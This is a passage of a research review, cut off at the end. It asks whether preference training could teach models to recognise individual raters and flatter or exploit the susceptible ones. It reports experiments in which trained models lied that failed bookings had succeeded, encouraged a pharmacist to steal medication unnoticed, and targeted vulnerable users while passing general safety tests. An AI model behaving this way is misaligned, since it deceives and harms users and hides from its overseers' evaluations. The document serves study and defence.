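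Rater-specific influence needs a clue like this in the model's input, and the payoff depends on how reliable the clue is. Suppose half the raters are café owners and half are newcomers to business. With invented figures, a deferential reply pleases a café owner 80% of the time and a newcomer 30%, and a harsh reply does the reverse. If their inputs look alike, either reply pleases 55% of raters on average. If the model can guess the type of rater correctly a fraction *a* of the time, and tailors its reply to the guess, the share it pleases is:

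a × 80% + (1 − a) × 30%

Tailored replies then please the rater 65% of the time if the model's guess is right 70% of the time, and 80% of the time if it is always right. But suppose a frank, polite reply would please both types 60% of the time. Tailoring every reply then increases the reward only if more than 60% of the guesses are right, so a weak clue may not help. The model could instead tailor just the replies for which the clue is clear.

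The clue must also affect the reward. When users rate their own conversations, it does, because the person it points to gives the rating. When a reward model gives the score, the clue has to be in the reward model's input. If the main model receives a stored profile but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, training does not directly reward using the profile to please that person.

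### Five kinds of clue

The same clue can point to different people, depending on whether raters wrote the prompts themselves.

| Clue | Raters who judge answers to other people's prompts | Raters who converse with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Points to the prompt's author | Points to the rater |
| Earlier turns | Contain the author's messages | Contain the rater's messages, and perhaps answers the rater chose |
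| Stored memory or profile | Describes the author, if anyone | Describes the rater |
| Topic and language | Point to the raters who receive such prompts | Reflect the rater's own interests and languages |
| Collection batch | Points to whoever was working at the time | Points to whoever was working at the time |

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons belong in the middle column. The raters behind Anthropic's early data and PRISM belong in the right-hand column, along with users who press a thumbs-up button.

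Even short prompts can reveal who wrote them. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 people in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half the prompts were no longer than about 98 characters. A classifier trained on some of each person's prompts identified the author of a new one 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess. A simpler method that counted words and two-word phrases reached 63.0%.

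These figures may be too high for a typical rater pool. Patel and colleagues chose the heaviest users, and they filtered prompts by language, length and content but not for repetition, so someone who kept pasting in the same template would be easy to recognise. However, they told people apart by internet address, which several people can share, and this would make individuals harder to recognise.

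In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test. They removed repeated conversations, used older conversations to identify who wrote newer ones, and included people who did not appear in the older data. They set their threshold so that they wrongly matched no more than 10% of these newcomers. On WildChat, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of the people they could have identified. Among roughly 30 users of AI coding tools, who had each supplied almost four times as many conversations, the figure was 50–75%.

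Rewriting prompts before the model receives them offers only partial protection. In Patel and colleagues' test, automatic paraphrasing cut accuracy from 64.2% to 42.9%. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting tools made little difference to how many people they could link, probably because one recognisable conversation was enough to link someone.

Earlier turns give the model more of the same person's writing. They can also reveal the rater's taste directly if the conversation continues from whichever answer the rater picked, because the model's input on the next turn then includes that answer.

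A stored memory or profile can identify someone without any analysis of their writing style, and a developer may not realise it is there. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models who had written various texts. In an early run through the coding tool Claude Code, the model's answer included the email address of the account holder, who had written the text. The researchers then switched almost entirely to a connection that did not pass on account details.

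*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that less personal details, in this case survey answers about people's online preferences, also helped to predict their ratings without any rater identifiers. An identifier can reveal more than a developer expects. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) reports that an MTurk worker's ID also identifies their account elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search for it can turn up product reviews they have written. A developer who needs to track raters should replace such IDs with random codes and keep the codes out of both models' inputs.

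A prompt's topic or language can reveal a rater's identity even if the rater has written nothing. If 15 accountants handle every question about tax, a tax question narrows a pool of 300 raters to 15. If only one rater reads Welsh, a Welsh prompt identifies that person. Pham and colleagues left non-English conversations out of their coding data partly because the language alone would have identified the few people who used it.

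The collection batch also narrows down who the rater could be. A date or a change in the instructions can show which week a prompt belongs to, and if ten people did all the rating that week, the rater must be one of those ten rather than any of the 60 people in the pool.

### Recognising the people who write examples

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) provides the best-known early evidence that language models pick up such clues. The researchers studied three data sets in which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences to test language understanding. In each, a minority of the writers had produced most of the examples. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, in three experiments.

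The first experiment added the writer's identifier to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but that gain could be due to chance.

Next, they removed the identifiers and trained BERT to recognise each data set's five most productive writers from the text alone. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer, and has a maximum of 1. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for OpenBookQA's busiest writer, who had produced 24% of the examples. On MNLI, where 380 writers shared the work more evenly, the scores were below 0.5. Writers who supplied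 more examples were generally easier to recognise.

Finally, the researchers tested BERT on writers whose examples were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. Results on the other two data sets were mixed. To check whether some writers just wrote harder examples, the researchers moved 10–30% of one prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI. So on the two smaller data sets, BERT's accuracy depended partly on having trained on other examples by the same writer.

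However, these people wrote the examples and did not rate a model's answers. A rater who only clicks on the better answer writes no such text. The findings apply most directly to raters who write their own prompts, and suggest that the busiest of these raters are the easiest to identify. Geva and colleagues also used a model that is tiny by current standards, so their recognition scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

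### Predicting how one person will rate

Recognising a rater helps a model only if it can also learn what that rater likes. Several later studies tested whether information about a person improves predictions of their ratings.

How a model receives a rater's identity can affect its accuracy. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each rater a set of numbers that the model learned during training. In one comparison on a data set of emotion labels, this raised accuracy from 63.0% to 70.0%, while adding the rater's identifier to the text lowered it to 60.9%.

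With a larger model, plain identifiers worked well. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five data sets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness or sentiment. They trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict individual ratings, using the same kind of design as many reward models. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little. Adding an identifier improved them much more, and adding both was no better than the identifier alone. None of this information meaningfully improved predictions for raters outside the training data.

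Most of the benefit from demographic details came from raters whose combination of details was unique. The model had apparently learned to identify individual raters by that combination, but little about how older or more educated people rate in general.

Pool size therefore affects how anonymous raters are. Suppose a profile records one of two genders, five age groups, five ethnic groups and five levels of education, and that all 250 combinations are equally common. About 93% of raters in a pool of 20 would have a unique profile, compared with almost none in a pool of 2,000. In practice, some combinations are rare, so even a large pool would include some people with unique profiles.

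Some of what an identifier reveals may not help a model sway the rater, though. In Orlikowski and colleagues' data, people mostly gave scores on a five-point scale, and a model can predict those scores better just by learning who tends to give high ones.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to the usual rating task. Its 32 trained raters compared pairs of answers to other people's conversations and chose A, B or neutral, making 4,200 judgements in all. A language model then predicted a rater's choice on a new pair from one to eight of that rater's past judgements, sometimes with the rater's explanations.

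The best recommended setup correctly predicted which answer a person would judge less harmful 58.1% of the time and which they would judge more helpful 55.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples. Across all setups, a person's own examples worked better than another person's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness than a rule that always predicted each person's most frequent label, and either difference could be due to chance.

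He and colleagues also looked at cases in which a rater had disagreed with the majority. The predictions matched the rater's choice in about 36–37% of these cases, whereas always predicting the majority view would never match. They interpret this as a real but modest individual signal. But a random guess among three options would be right a third of the time, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The most stable trait they found was how often a person chose neutral, which again gives a model no information about how to please them.

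These results suggest that a few clicks on other people's conversations reveal little about a rater's tastes. A model might learn more from hundreds of judgements, or if it were newer than the ones He and colleagues used, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also learn regularities that come from the way a data set was collected. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. In both, raters conversed with the models themselves. The researchers trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each data set, so that any given person's comparisons were in 20 subsets and missing from five. They then calculated, for each comparison:

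memorisation = P(correct prediction when trained on it) − P(correct prediction when not trained on it)

A high value means that the reward model had to see the comparison, or others from the same person, to get it right.

In Community Alignment, information about the user was one of the best predictors of this value. The effect came mainly from people with no more than a secondary education, whose choices the reward model predicted much less well when it had not trained on them. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less formal education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward model was memorising a trait of this group through their prompts and preferences.

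Wave and education level overlap almost completely, so the study cannot show which of them mattered. It measured only associations, and each comparison was left out of training only five times. Developers still have reason to check whether prompts from different batches can be told apart, because a reward model that learns separate preferences for each batch could reward the main model for doing the same.

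In PRISM, the strongest predictor of a rater's preference was which of 21 models had written each answer. The reward model learned to favour the style of certain models and had to memorise the cases in which a rater preferred another. This clue identifies the model that wrote an answer rather than the rater, but it shows how readily a reward model uses incidental patterns in how data was collected.

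### Naming a writer from a single text

Current models can sometimes even name a writer they were never trained to recognise. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 received one review at a time, with no web search, list of candidates or writing samples, and named the right reviewer 55% of the time. A list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of the reviews from 55% to 76%.

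Desai and colleagues found that the model was better at identifying writers it was already familiar with. They had it rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of those by people who had not posted there. More reasoning helped mainly with people the model was slightly familiar with, though at the highest reasoning setting it also identified who wrote about 8% of comments from accounts it had rated as unfamiliar.

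Specialists may be easier for a model to identify than general crowdworkers, because academics, lawyers and writers have often published a good deal under their own names. If they write their own prompts, a model may recognise some of them in the first conversation. A rater who has published nothing probably can't be recognised that early.

Training could change that if it includes many prompts from the same person, as Anthropic's early data did. Patel and colleagues' classifier needed only 20 prompts per person. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) shows that fine-tuning a model on many samples from one person can let an attacker work out that the person contributed, even without the exact samples.

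That attack concerns models that learn to reproduce people's text. In RLHF, training adjusts the model's answers and uses the prompts only as input, so the model may retain less of a rater's writing. But it would only need to associate a familiar way of writing with the kind of answer that had earned high ratings before, without being able to name or quote the rater. None of these studies tested whether repeated training on prompts from unpublished raters makes those raters recognisable in this way. Even if it does, a model might not exploit the clue.

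### A leak test

A developer can measure how much a model's input reveals by trying to predict the rater from it:

1. Save exactly what the main model receives before it answers, including instructions, stored memories, earlier turns and any metadata. Test the reward model's input separately, with the answers included.
2. Remove repeated prompts, and take the same number of inputs from each rater. Use the older ones for training and the newer ones for testing, and keep each conversation on one side of the split.
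3. Train a simple word-counting classifier to name the rater, then try a strong language model on the same task.
4. Compare the accuracy with chance, which is one divided by the number of raters.

If raters' shares of the test inputs are unequal, the right baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the rater with the largest share. If that rater accounts for 30% of the inputs, 30% accuracy would not be evidence of a leak.

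The table shows how this might work for two pools. The last two rows use invented results.

| | 20 raters | 2,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 400 (20 each) | 4,000 (2 each) |
| Accuracy by chance | 5% | 0.05% |
| Correct answers by chance, on average | 20 | 2 |
| Score that luck would produce about 2% of the time | 30 or more | 6 or more |
| Correct answers in the test | 240 (60%) | 1,200 (30%) |
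| Accuracy as a multiple of chance | 12 | 600 |

Both pools reveal information about who their raters are, since the classifier would almost never score this well by chance. The large pool looks 50 times worse when accuracy is given as a multiple of chance, but the classifier recognises its raters only half as often. A developer should therefore report the accuracy as well as the multiple, because the accuracy shows how often a model could tailor an answer to the right person.

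Patel and colleagues' results suggest that a larger pool gives limited protection if each person still writes many prompts. With 20 prompts per person, the word-counting method recognised 76.9% of authors among 100 people and 62.3% among 1,034. Dividing a fixed number of prompts among more people helped more. With about 5,000 prompts in total, accuracy fell from 62.7% for 500 people writing ten each to 38.7% for 1,034 people writing five each.

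Repeating the test with one clue removed shows where a leak comes from. If accuracy in the 20-person pool fell from 60% to 8% without stored profiles, the developer could largely solve the problem by removing them. If it stayed at 60%, the raters' own wording or choice of topics would be the likely cause, and the developer might have to give them other people's prompts to rate. Low accuracy is less conclusive than high accuracy, because a stronger model might find clues the classifier missed. The test is also worth running on groups of raters, such as recruitment waves or countries.

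A second check tests whether recognising raters would be of any use to the model. The developer trains two reward models on the same comparisons, one with a random code for each rater and one without, and tests both on new comparisons from the same people. If the codes do not improve predictions, there is little sign of individual tastes for a model to exploit, even if the raters are easy to recognise. The reward model with the codes should be used only for this test, never to train the main model.

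## Experiments in which models learn to treat particular people differently

A leak test shows whether a model could tell its raters apart, but it doesn't show whether training would lead the model to treat them differently. Williams and colleagues began the work on that second question by training models on approval and disapproval from simulated users.

### Training on simulated approval

The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In each, the model could please the user by doing something a careful assistant should avoid:

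- **Therapy.** A user describes a problem such as drinking or gambling and wants to hear that it is fine to carry on.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.
- **Advice.** A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

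Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The model in training was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT‑4o mini did so.

The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of each batch of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single answers marked good or bad and so needs no paired comparisons. The updated model produced the next batch, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

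When every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply, the model learned to give it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested watching the inventory so that nobody would notice. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

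### Flattery for one user in fifty

Real users would not all reward such replies, so the researchers next mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users (the paper calls them "gameable") gave high ratings for encouragement, and the others gave high ratings for sound advice. Each conversation began with a stored profile listing the user's age, occupation, history and character traits. The traits implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

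Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also showed the trained model two profiles of a user that differed only in character traits. It encouraged the gullible version of the user and advised the independent version properly.

The method of choosing training examples may help explain how so few users could have this effect. Suppose a batch of 160 conversations includes three with susceptible users, or about 2%. Only the ten best-rated conversations become positive examples, so those three could make up 30% of them. Real thumbs-up buttons may similarly give a minority of users disproportionate influence if people press them only when they are unusually pleased.

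The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to reason before replying, its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user and hardly ever led to a safer answer.

### Which clues were enough

Because a profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually direct clue, Williams and colleagues also tried other clues in the therapy setting, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users.

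| What distinguished the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the profile (red or blue) | The model learned to target faster than with the "gullible" profiles |
| No profile, but a message that made the difference fairly clear | Also faster |
| No profile, and a message that made the difference hard to see | The model struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing at the start of the conversation | 75% of conversations with susceptible users became harmful, and 20% of those with others |

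The favourite-colour result matters most for a rater pool because it shows that a model can use a clue unrelated to flattery, as long as the clue reliably accompanies people who reward flattery. An account number or a turn of phrase could work just as well. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the learning by making the model more careful.

The last row shows that a model can also find out who it is talking to during a conversation. It made more mistakes this way, treating users as susceptible in a fifth of its conversations with those who were not.

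### Tests and remedies that missed the problem

Targeted behaviour is hard to find with general tests because they may not contain the clue that triggers it. The researchers gave their trained models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, any difference from the original model disappeared.

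They also tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the general tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used GPT‑4o mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped inventing successful bookings and began talking users out of their plans, such as by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed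 much of this subtler behaviour.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline cases to produce them. A developer who filters ratings this way should therefore test the model afterwards on conversations that contain the same clues as the training data.

### Why paid raters are harder to target

Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are less exposed than users because the model generally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. The main exception they name is when raters converse with the model themselves, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant.

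This argument about rater-specific influence is sound. It depends on what the model receives, so a volunteer who judges answers to strangers' prompts has the same protection as a paid contractor.

### When targeting pays

In the earlier café-owner example, the two types of rater were equally common. Rare types are harder to target, because even a fairly good clue will mostly point to the wrong people.

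Suppose flattery raises the rating by 1 with a fraction p of raters and lowers it by 1 with the rest. Flattering everyone changes the average rating by:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above one half. If 2% of raters like flattery, flattering everyone costs 0.96 points per answer.

Now suppose a clue appears with probability s when the rater is susceptible and with probability f when the rater is not. If the model flatters only when it finds the clue, the average rating changes by:

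p × s − (1 − p) × f

This is positive when s/f is greater than (1 − p)/p, that is, when the clue makes it more likely than not that the rater is susceptible. When p is 2%, the clue must be more than 49 times as likely to appear with a susceptible rater as with anyone else.

| Share of raters who like flattery | How many times likelier the clue must be | The same, if flattery costs only 0.1 with other raters | Most that targeting could gain per 1,000 answers |
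|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 | 1.9 | 50 points |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 4.9 | 20 points |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,999 | about 200 | 0.5 points |

Suppose only one rater in the pool enjoys flattery. With a pool of 2,000 instead of 20, the clue must be about 100 times stronger as evidence, and the model's maximum gain is 100 times smaller. If everyone rates an equal share, the model also gets only a hundredth as many examples of this rater's taste.

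A large pool gives much less protection against strong clues. If the input contains a unique account number, f is zero and the clue passes the test in a pool of any size. Writing style may also be a strong enough clue. Patel and colleagues' classifier was right more than half the time among 1,034 people, and a clue that reliable passes the test even when each person is only about a thousandth of the pool.

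A larger pool also helps less when many raters share a weakness. If 100 people in a pool of 2,000 enjoy flattery, they are again one in 20, and the clue needs to be only 19 times as likely to come from one of them as from another rater to make the odds even.

A weak clue that a user is susceptible might be enough in an evenly divided pool but not in a more typical one. When Williams and colleagues gave both groups identical openings, the model treated susceptible users harmfully 3.75 times as often as the others (75% against 20%). Under the payoffs above, acting on a signal of that strength would increase the model's average reward only if more than about 21% of users were susceptible. With a smaller share, the model would have to limit its flattery to the clearest cases. The researchers expected the two percentages to change with the share of susceptible users.

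These figures only illustrate how size and identifiability interact. Real gains and losses will rarely be equal, and the third column of the table shows how much this matters. If most raters barely mind a little flattery, a much weaker clue to the rater's identity is enough for the strategy to be rewarded. The calculation also assumes that the model produces the strategy during training, which has to happen before training can reinforce it.

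### What changed with other models and another training method

The 2% result depended on a clear clue in a stored profile. The subtler clues were tested on an even mix of users, which made the task easier. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied subtle clues using 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings, and half the users in each were susceptible.

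In the therapy setting, the profile again described the user's character. In the advice and politics settings, the only clue was how the user wrote. Susceptible users sounded as if they wanted validation in the advice setting, and sounded firmly committed to their views in the politics setting. The researchers had another language model rewrite some of the messages to make the difference clearer.

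They also used a different training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same prompt (five here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the KTO experiments, the training could pick out one unusual answer from a whole batch of conversations. GRPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one in its few attempts at that prompt, so a model that almost never gives harmful answers has less chance to learn from them.

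A separate AI judge scored how harmful each reply was. Targeting was the gap in harm between susceptible and other users. Its relation to model size depended on the setting:

| Setting | Correlation between model size and targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted susceptible users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting in steps. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and targeting. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerability did not reliably change the result. The larger models became clearly safer, as in the therapy setting, only when the two groups no longer wrote differently.

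This suggests that larger models respond more cautiously when told explicitly that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a person's tone. If raters write their own prompts, removing their profiles may therefore still leave the model an important clue in their tone.

Safety training also affected how much models targeted therapy users. Two models with about 7 billion parameters that were trained without it targeted these users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size targeted them very little. Three Qwen models began training with no gap between the two groups, but one of them still ended with a larger gap than smaller models in its family.

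Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would learn to target. The exception was a sycophancy test. Models that scored better on it before training targeted less in the advice setting (a correlation of −0.87), but the correlation was not statistically significant in the other two settings. A good score on the sycophancy test is therefore some reassurance about targeting based on one kind of clue, but not about targeting in general.

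The correlations are based on only 11 models, all small and several generations old. The researchers recorded the largest gap at any point in training, so the results describe each model at its worst, not necessarily as it was when training ended. Three human raters broadly agreed with the AI judge that measured harm. The simulated users' ratings are less certain, because a second language model often disagreed with them.

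### How far simulated users can be trusted

These experiments show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how often real people do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. For instance, their booking tool never works, and simulated users who take up a harmful habit have a good experience and reward the chatbot for it. They argue that the results still matter as long as a small minority of real users sometimes rate this way, which seems a modest assumption.

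The assumption about clues is harder to meet. When 2% of users were susceptible, the experiment gave the model a profile that made it almost obvious which users they were. Nobody has shown that a model can learn to target so small a minority from writing style alone.

Tests with simulated users may also be too optimistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones across 16 types of chatbot use, and found that simulated users tended to miss the frictions that real people bring to a conversation. The study didn't examine how users rate responses. But if real people are also less predictable as raters, it would be harder for a model to learn what pleases each of them.

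Developers have trained models on real users' reactions, as OpenAI did for the GPT‑4o update. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes another example, a method called RLUF, which trains a reward model to predict whether users of a live product will react positively. Its developers reported an improvement in live use, along with pressure toward reward hacking, meaning higher scores without the intended improvement. Neither group of developers separated users who reward flattery from those who do not, so neither case can show whether the model treated them differently.

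No published experiment appears to have trained a model on ratings from real people it could tell apart and then tested whether it had adapted to each of them. Such a study could avoid the ethical problems of encouraging real people to drink or gamble by using harmless differences between raters, such as a taste for praise or for branding advice.

### Finished models that know who is asking

There is much more evidence that finished models adjust to a user when given information about that user. None of the following studies uses people's approval to train the model, so they concern adjustment to a user, not learning to please a rater.

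To measure general over-agreement, Jain, Calacci and colleagues gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from online posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background information, with the past conversations of one of the study's 38 students, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

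| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT‑4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT‑5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

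A short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations in three of the five models, perhaps partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers discarded more than a third of the students' conversations after the model responded to them with nonsense.

Most of this change does not seem to be adjustment to the individual. The rise in sycophantic advice was not significantly related to how well the model understood the student's personality, but the mirroring of political views did depend on how well the model had inferred the student's politics. Each one-point improvement in that inference, on a five-point scale, brought the model's explanations closer to the student's views by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT‑4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale.

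Meta's study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these effects by giving models the wrong person's profile. The researchers wrote about 3,300 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile. The right profile, placed directly before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference.

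All 14 models became more agreeable with the right profile, but the rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the average rise shrank to 2.4 points. Past conversations had an effect of about 2 points, smaller than that of a profile, and it hardly mattered whose conversations they were.

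The contrast between right and wrong profiles is good evidence that a profile's content matters. But the messages were written to suit the people in the profiles, so a matching profile may also have made a claim more believable, for instance by confirming experience the user mentioned. The people were invented, so the figures do not measure how often real users receive such answers.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) compared how user profiles and memories of earlier conversations affected 13 models. An AI judge scored how well each answer resisted drifting toward the user's preferences, with 100 as the best score. Adding a profile cut the score by more than half in 11 of the models. GPT‑5.4's score, for example, fell from 76 to 10. Memories also lowered scores, but only about a quarter as much as profiles did.

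When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. They also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different sets of personal information. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and specific to a particular profile in only 5.5%. These results suggest that models are broadly inclined to side with whoever is asking, and that they use the profile mainly to determine which side that is.

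Some of this drift may be what users want, since the score does not separate welcome personalisation from giving up a correct answer. The drift was also hard to remove. Asking GPT‑5.4 mini to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its score from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 without that information.

### Using a weakness that someone discloses

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would exploit a user's vulnerability for a business, which is more serious than agreeing with a known user. They put 15 models in the role of a company's chat assistant and set up 540 everyday choices between two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then secretly instructed it to promote the other.

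Each customer also disclosed something personal. For example, one said that money was extremely tight, and a matching customer said that money was not an issue. The researchers measured how much more often the secret goal led a model to use the disclosure to sway the first customer than the second.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used a customer's disclosed distress or financial strain to do it. Across the nine open models, distress raised this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points and financial strain by 10.4. When the instructions promised the model 100 points for success and asked it to think about the customer's wants and fears, the effects grew to 11.6 and 15.8 percentage points. However, models were slightly less likely to exploit a customer who admitted knowing little about the subject than one who claimed to know a lot.

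Newer models were not consistently better or worse. GPT‑6.1 Sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT‑5.4 mini did promote it, but was less likely to exploit customers short of money than other customers. Gemini 3.6 Flash had some of the largest effects, at 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money. The two GPT results show that a capable model does not have to behave this way.

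This study shows that many models can already connect a disclosed weakness with a way to use it, so training on ratings would not have to teach them that skill from the beginning. But the goal came from an instruction rather than from ratings, so the study doesn't show that ratings would lead models to use the skill.

### When the user is also the rater

When a user also rates the model's answers, adjusting to the user means adjusting to a rater. Suppose the baker's stored profile mentions that she dislikes criticism. A finished model may soften its review because of this. If she gives the review a thumbs up and the developer trains the model on her rating, the training reinforces the link between her profile and the softer answer.

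If an accountant who has never met the baker rates the review instead, softening it for her may not earn a higher rating. The accountant may even mark it down for leaving out the cancellations. The baker's profile can still affect training if the accountant sees it and prefers a gentle review because of it, but the model would then be learning what accountants think suits the baker.

A developer who wants to use ratings from both users and outsiders could therefore keep profiles out of the model's input whenever the user's own approval counts toward the reward, and have outsiders rate the personalised answers. This would remove the kind of clue that worked at 2% in the therapy experiment. But users could still reveal information about themselves in their messages, and the developer would lose some useful information about what individuals want.

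## How much knowing a person adds to persuasion

Keeping profiles away from a model is worth the trouble only if knowing about people makes the model much better at influencing them. Experiments with simulated users can't settle this, because the researchers decide in advance what those users will like. Trials with real people can help, especially if they compare how persuasive the same model is with and without personal information. The difference measures how much the information adds to a message that would work on most people anyway.

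### Debates with and without personal information

The best-known positive result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. They told half of the opponents the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and instructed GPT-4 to use these details to argue more convincingly.

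GPT-4 with personal information about people raised the odds of them moving toward its side by 81.2% compared with human opponents who lacked that information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. The same information had no detectable benefit for human opponents.

The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and raised the p-value to 0.07. The estimated gain in odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. This means that when one version was more persuasive than the other, it would be the informed one about 60% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 69%. The trial had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to distinguish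 a large gain from none.

### Larger trials find a small gain

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages that GPT-4 tailored on the spot to each person's demographic and political details. In the trial, which covered four issues and 8,587 people, GPT-4's messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones did no better than the untailored ones, within the margin of error. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

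The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

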